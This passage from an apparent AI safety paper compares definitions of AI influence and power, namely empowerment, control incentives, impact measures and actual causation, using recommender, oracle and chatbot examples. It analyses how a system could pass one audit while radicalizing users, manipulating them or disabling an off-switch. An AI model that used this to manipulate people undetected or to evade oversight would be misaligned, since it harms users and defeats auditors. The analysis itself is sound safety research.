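| Recommender, version B | 0.215 | No | +50 | 83% |
| Ordinary oracle, healthy bank | 0.62 | Yes | +85 | 89% |
| Ordinary oracle, shaky bank | 0.62 | Yes | +35 | 89% |
| Counterfactual oracle, healthy bank | 0.62 | No | 0 | 0% |
| Counterfactual oracle, shaky bank | 0.62 | No | +35 | 89% |
| Each of two recommenders, either one sufficient | 0 | No | 0 | 83%, together with the other |
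| Idle recommender | 0.215 | No | 0 | 0% |
| Recommender that leaves the video up | 0.215 | No | 0 | 83%, if omissions count |

The oracle figures are for weeks in which the newspaper prints the answer. The answer "run" then leads to a run with probability 0.95, and "no run" leads to one with probability 0.10, which gives a channel capacity of 0.62 bits. For the last column, we assume that a single background variable, depositors' nervousness, determines whether a run happens at each level of risk. Of 95 runs that follow the answer "run", 85 (89%) would not have happened if the answer had been "no run". The two recommenders earn clicks as in version A, and both show the provocative post.

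Only three of the nine cases count as influence under all four definitions: version A and the ordinary oracle at each bank. In each, a single agent does the harm and benefits from it.

### Question, comparison and model

Some of the disagreements arise because the definitions measure different things. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, so the idle recommender scores as high as version A. The instrumental control incentive depends on how the agent gets its utility, so it is the only definition that distinguishes version A from version B.

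A "yes" in the incentive column does not always mean harm, either. Suppose moderate users clicked 5 times and extreme users 2 times, whichever post they saw. The neutral post would get 4.7 clicks on average and the provocative post 3.2, so the recommender would show the neutral post and radicalize nobody. It would still have an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because the neutral post would get only 3.2 clicks if users held the opinions that the provocative post produces.

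Definitions also disagree when they compare the agent's action with different alternatives. At the shaky bank, the impact measure compares the printed "run" with silence, which gives 35 points. The 89% figure for actual causation compares it with the answer "no run". If actual causation also used silence as the alternative, the printed answer would have caused only 35 of the 95 runs, or 37%. Both percentages are correct, but a newspaper that wanted to look harmless would quote the one based on silence.

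The comparison also explains why the definitions disagree about the two recommenders. The definitions in the first three columns hold the other app's post fixed at "provocative", so neither app can change anything. The Halpern-Pearl definition also covers what would have happened if the other app had behaved differently.

The remaining differences come from the model. The last column assumes that the provocative post never makes anyone more moderate. In the two-way population described earlier, every user who is extreme after the neutral post would have been moderate after the provocative one, so the idle recommender's share would rise from 0% to 100%. No trial of the two posts could distinguish the two populations. For the counterfactual oracle at the healthy bank, the share could be as high as 50%.

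The results also depend on where the modeler draws the boundary of the agent, as they did for the Q-learner. If one company owned both apps and the auditor treated them as one agent, that agent would have an empowerment of 0.215 bits and an impact of 50 points. It would also have an instrumental control incentive, because it would gain 3 clicks per user through opinion.

### Failing to prevent a harm

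The recommender that leaves the video up has zero impact because the impact measure compares inaction with itself. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, analyze a case with the same structure. A homeowner is on vacation in hot, dry weather, a neighbor does not water the flowers, and they die. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equation is

flowers die = hot weather × (1 − watering)

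The flowers would have lived if the weather had been cool or if the neighbor had watered them, so the heat and the neighbor's omission are both causes of their death under the original Halpern-Pearl definition. Philosophers accept this equation for the flowers' survival but disagree about whether the omission is a cause. Some say omissions are never causes, some say they always are, and some give them a secondary status. Others say it depends on whether the neighbor was supposed to water the flowers.

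Halpern and Hitchcock represent these views by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. An event counts as a cause only if the world that shows the outcome depends on it is at least as normal as the actual world. For the recommender, that is the world in which the activist uploads the video, the recommender hides it and the user stays moderate. If the platform's rules require the recommender to hide such videos, that world is at least as normal as the actual world, and leaving the video up is a cause. If treating inaction as normal makes that world less normal than the actual world, only the upload is a cause.

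This makes the verdict depend on expectations, which a developer can influence. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a neighbor who was asked to water a homeowner's flowers but is known to be unreliable. They ask whether people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. They suspect that such a neighbor would be no less culpable, though people might see the omission as less of a cause. Similarly, a platform that had never moderated anything could have its inaction treated as less of a cause. Counting every omission as a cause has the opposite drawback, because it includes all the neighbors whom nobody asked to help.

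It can also be unclear what counts as an omission. A recommender always produces some feed, so showing the video could equally be described as its choice. If the baseline were a feed that hides the video, the recommender's impact would be 50 points, as in version B.

Inaction also has more than one definition. Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is present but takes no action, and report that Armstrong and Levinstein instead imagine that the system was never turned on. If the activist made the video only because the recommender offered an audience, the video would not exist had the recommender never been turned on. Leaving it up could therefore count as a large impact under Armstrong and Levinstein's definition.

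Some measures avoid the problem by not using inaction. Overman and Bayati compare each action with a cautious one, which here would presumably be to hide the video. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness score compares an action with every available alternative, so it gives the recommender 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if we ignore costs. They also require the alternative to be better for the outcome in question. In their example, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them still die and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and none for the other five.

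A score of zero impact is therefore reasonable for a system whose only duty is to leave things alone, but wrong for a platform with a duty to moderate. Auditors cannot fix this just by measuring change from the starting state, because that baseline gives systems an incentive to interfere.

### Harm that passes a test

To decide which disagreements matter for safety, one can ask whether a system could pass under one definition while doing harm that another registers.

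Side effects that an agent has no incentive to cause meet this test. Version B and the counterfactual oracle both pass a check for instrumental control incentives, yet Version B makes half its users extreme and the oracle adds 35 bank runs per 100 weeks at the shaky bank. Both effects appear in the impact column.

A defender of incentive tests could reply that unintended effects are less dangerous because the agent is not searching for ways to produce them. Farquhar and colleagues use a computing analogy to explain when this is true. Making users type out a delete command prevents accidental deletion but does not stop an attacker. Removing an agent's incentive to change opinions is like removing the attacker, but it does not protect opinions that a single post can overturn by accident.

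The distinction between means and side effects still matters for judging an agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main one, and the five survive only because hitting the one person stops the trolley. People typically find diverting the trolley less permissible in the variant, where the death is a means to the rescue, even though the number of deaths is the same. The number of users radicalized is likewise the same in versions A and B.

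Influence spread over several systems also meets the test. If both apps start with neutral posts, the first to switch to the provocative post raises its clicks from 2.3 to 3.8 and has influence under all four definitions. The second app can then switch without changing anyone's opinion, and it has no influence under the first three definitions. If an auditor now retests the first app, it has no influence under those three either. Neither app can undo the harm alone or gain clicks by trying.

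Carey also notes that when agents observe and respond to each other's policies, incentives may arise that a single-agent diagram rules out. Testing the apps separately could miss these incentives, so a regulator needs to test them together and vary their policies together.

People can also lose control while their options stay open. Carey gives the example of a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, and stopping is worth 0 to everyone. Left alone, users ask for whichever option is worth more to them, but manipulated users ask for the other one.

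Suppose the chatbot obeys every request. The average benefit per user is 0.5 without manipulation and −0.5 with it. In both cases, an auditor who tested whether users could end the conversation would find that the button always worked, and the user's empowerment over whether the conversation continues is 1 bit. But manipulated users never get the result they value. A measure of whether people attain their goals would detect this if it assessed those goals independently of their requests.

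The loss can also accumulate through many actions that each do little harm. Yang and colleagues prove that an assistant disempowers a bystander if it takes harmful actions often enough for their total harm to exceed any gains the bystander makes elsewhere. For example, ignoring discounting, if an assistant takes 20 more such actions than the reference assistant and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by 0.1 bits, the bystander is worse off unless other effects bring gains of at least 2 bits. Checking each action against a threshold of, say, 0.5 bits would not reveal this.

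### Does unused capacity matter?

Taken literally, the test excludes the idle recommender. It has 0.215 bits of empowerment, but it does no harm for another definition to register.

The argument for counting unused capacity anyway is that safety tests have to predict what a system will do after conditions change. For the idle recommender, showing the neutral post yields only 0.2 more clicks than showing the provocative one. If interest in neutral posts fell by more than 5%, its best policy would be to show everyone the provocative post, and half its users would become extreme. Empowerment is the only measure in the table that indicates this risk before the change.

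*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes a more general version of this point, treating a system's capacity to influence people as an early sign that it will have an incentive to do so. A system that barely affects people will probably have no incentive to change them, because doing so would be impossible or not worth the effort. But if a system can easily influence people, it will often have such an incentive, because its reward usually depends on what they do.

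*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues mathematically that capability itself is dangerous. It considers an agent that maximizes a proxy, an imperfect measure of what people want. If the agent is capable enough, it will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. An agent with sufficiently limited capability can improve on present performance using the same kind of proxy. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

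However, the result supports weakening optimization more directly than it supports removing options. The paper limits capability by keeping the agent's choices close to those it would make without the proxy. This restricts how hard the agent pursues its reward but leaves every action available. A recommender could satisfy such a limit and still have the unused capacity to show the provocative post.

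Unused capacity is too common to be a useful warning sign. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the gap between a person's empowerment and realised influence the capacity margin, and argue that a large margin is not a deficiency in the person's behavior. Someone with N possible goals needs at most log₂ N bits to pursue them, however many bits the environment offers. In their random environments, people who pursued their goals as well as possible left 15% of their empowerment unused on average. The same reasoning applies to an AI system, which will usually have many options that its task does not require.

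On the republican view of freedom, which underlies Oberman's model of an AI adviser, unused power is a harm in itself, so the idle recommender would meet the test.

For most safety work, it makes more sense to treat unused capacity as a risk. The size of the risk depends on how much damage the unused action would do and how small a change would make the agent take it. For the idle recommender, the damage is 50 points and the change is 0.2 clicks. Empowerment measures neither, so it would be the same if the gap were 3 clicks, which would be far less worrying. Removing a harmful action that an agent never uses can also have little effect on its current performance. Deleting the provocative post, for example, would not reduce the idle recommender's clicks today.

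### Disagreements about units and wording

Some disagreements disappear once auditors translate between the definitions. If a fixed rule converts one definition's results into another's for every system, choosing one over the other cannot cause auditors to approve a harmful system. The simplest example is measuring influence in bits or in nats, which differ only by a constant factor.

In the case of the two recommenders, the original and modified versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition can almost be translated into each other. Each post is a cause under the original version and part of a cause under the modified one. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the original. An auditor who used the modified version and counted partial causes would therefore never accuse a system that would be cleared under the original. But the auditor could clear a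 system that would be accused under the original, so the translation is not exact.

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation also have more in common than their names suggest. Krakovna and colleagues write both in the form

deviation = Σ weight × f(value from the baseline state − value from the current state)

One measure defines value as the reachability of a state, and the other defines it as an attainable reward. The two kinds of value coincide if each state has its own reward function, which equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cannot return to a state later in the same episode. The choice of f is a real disagreement, because it determines whether gains count as well as losses, and therefore whether the agents in the off-switch test disabled the switch.

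Confusion over the word "empowerment" can affect safety tests. Yang and colleagues use it for realised influence, which depends on the agent's actual policy. In their example, two agents are locked in separate rooms and only one has a key. They write that the agent with the key has more of this influence even if it never leaves. That is true of capacity, but a key the agent never uses adds nothing to its realised influence. An auditor who assumed that "empowerment" in a report meant capacity could conclude that an agent had no key when it had one but had not used it yet.

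### Matching definitions to tasks

When Halpern proposed the modified version of actual causation, he wrote that he knew of no convincing way to show that any definition was the right one. He thought the best one could do was show that a definition was useful. The same standard suits the other definitions, which are useful for different tasks.

The instrumental control incentive is the best starting point for ruling out manipulation, provided that the auditor counts training as part of the agent and checks every optimal policy. It distinguishes a recommender that gains by changing people from one that does not. Empowerment would give both of them the same score as the idle recommender, so a developer who relied on it might restrict a harmless system or learn to ignore high scores.

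An impact penalty also suits this task poorly because it gives the system a new reason to control the variable. Farquhar and colleagues mention that the law may forbid anyone to influence market prices deliberately. A trading system penalized for moving a price would have a reason to hold that price near its baseline, which may also be illegal.

An incentive is only part of what people mean by manipulation, though. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* also lists intent, covertness and harm. None of the table's four columns measures covertness, so a recommender that openly argued for extreme views would get the same results as one that hid its purpose.

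An impact measure is the right tool for limiting change, whatever the motive. Version B would pass an incentive test, and a path-specific objective has the same weakness because it lets the protected variable drift. Actual causation can't replace an impact measure because it requires an outcome that has already happened. The drawback of an impact measure is that someone must defend the choice of baseline. The system that leaves the video up passes if the baseline is inaction, and the system may prevent people from changing their own minds if the baseline is the starting state.

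To monitor for power-seeking, an auditor needs to measure what an agent could do with its growing resources. Empowerment suits this task if the auditor calculates it repeatedly over the agent's own future options, because a single measurement would miss capacity that builds up later, as in the adviser model. POWER and attainable utility preservation also show whether new options would help the agent pursue various goals, but the results depend on which goals the auditor includes.

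Realised influence would be a dangerous substitute for empowerment, because it can be zero for an agent that always does the same thing. Carey suggests describing the worry about agents acquiring power as an instrumental control incentive on the agent's survival or its access to computing power. This works only for resources the auditor included in the diagram, and an agent could acquire power through something else. An impact measure that covered only opinions would likewise miss an agent that was collecting passwords. Empowerment raises false alarms, however, because it also flags harmless options and options the agent will never use.

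A measure for monitoring human control has to apply to people and account for their goals. Individual power does this at the design stage. For a system in use, a company could track the second lower bound that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose estimating from logs. Suppose outcomes would satisfy a randomly chosen goal 25% of the time. The bound is then 0.64 bits if people achieve the goals they pursue 70% of the time, and 0.08 bits if that rate falls to 40%. The company has to know what its users were trying to do, which click logs alone do not show.

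Using the person's empowerment instead could favor the toggle board, where people have many options but get nothing they want. Measuring only the AI system's impact on the world would not show whether people could still get what they want. If the company measured only its own users, it would also miss the effects on bystanders.

Blame depends on actual causation, what each agent believed, and which alternatives it had. If we assigned blame by causation alone, we would blame some people for accidents nobody could have foreseen.

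The choice of norms also matters. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment about a professor and an administrative assistant who take a receptionist's last two pens. Only the assistant was allowed to take one, and there would have been no problem if either had refrained. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. A later replication found a smaller difference in the same direction. An auditor who left norms out of the model would treat the two as equal causes, but letting a company supply the norms would let it influence the auditor's verdict on the company.

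The other definitions match blame less well. When the two apps are assessed separately, neither has an instrumental control incentive or any impact, and each company could use those results to argue that it did nothing wrong. Empowerment is too low for the two apps, at zero each, and too high for the idle recommender, at 0.215 bits, even though that recommender radicalized nobody.
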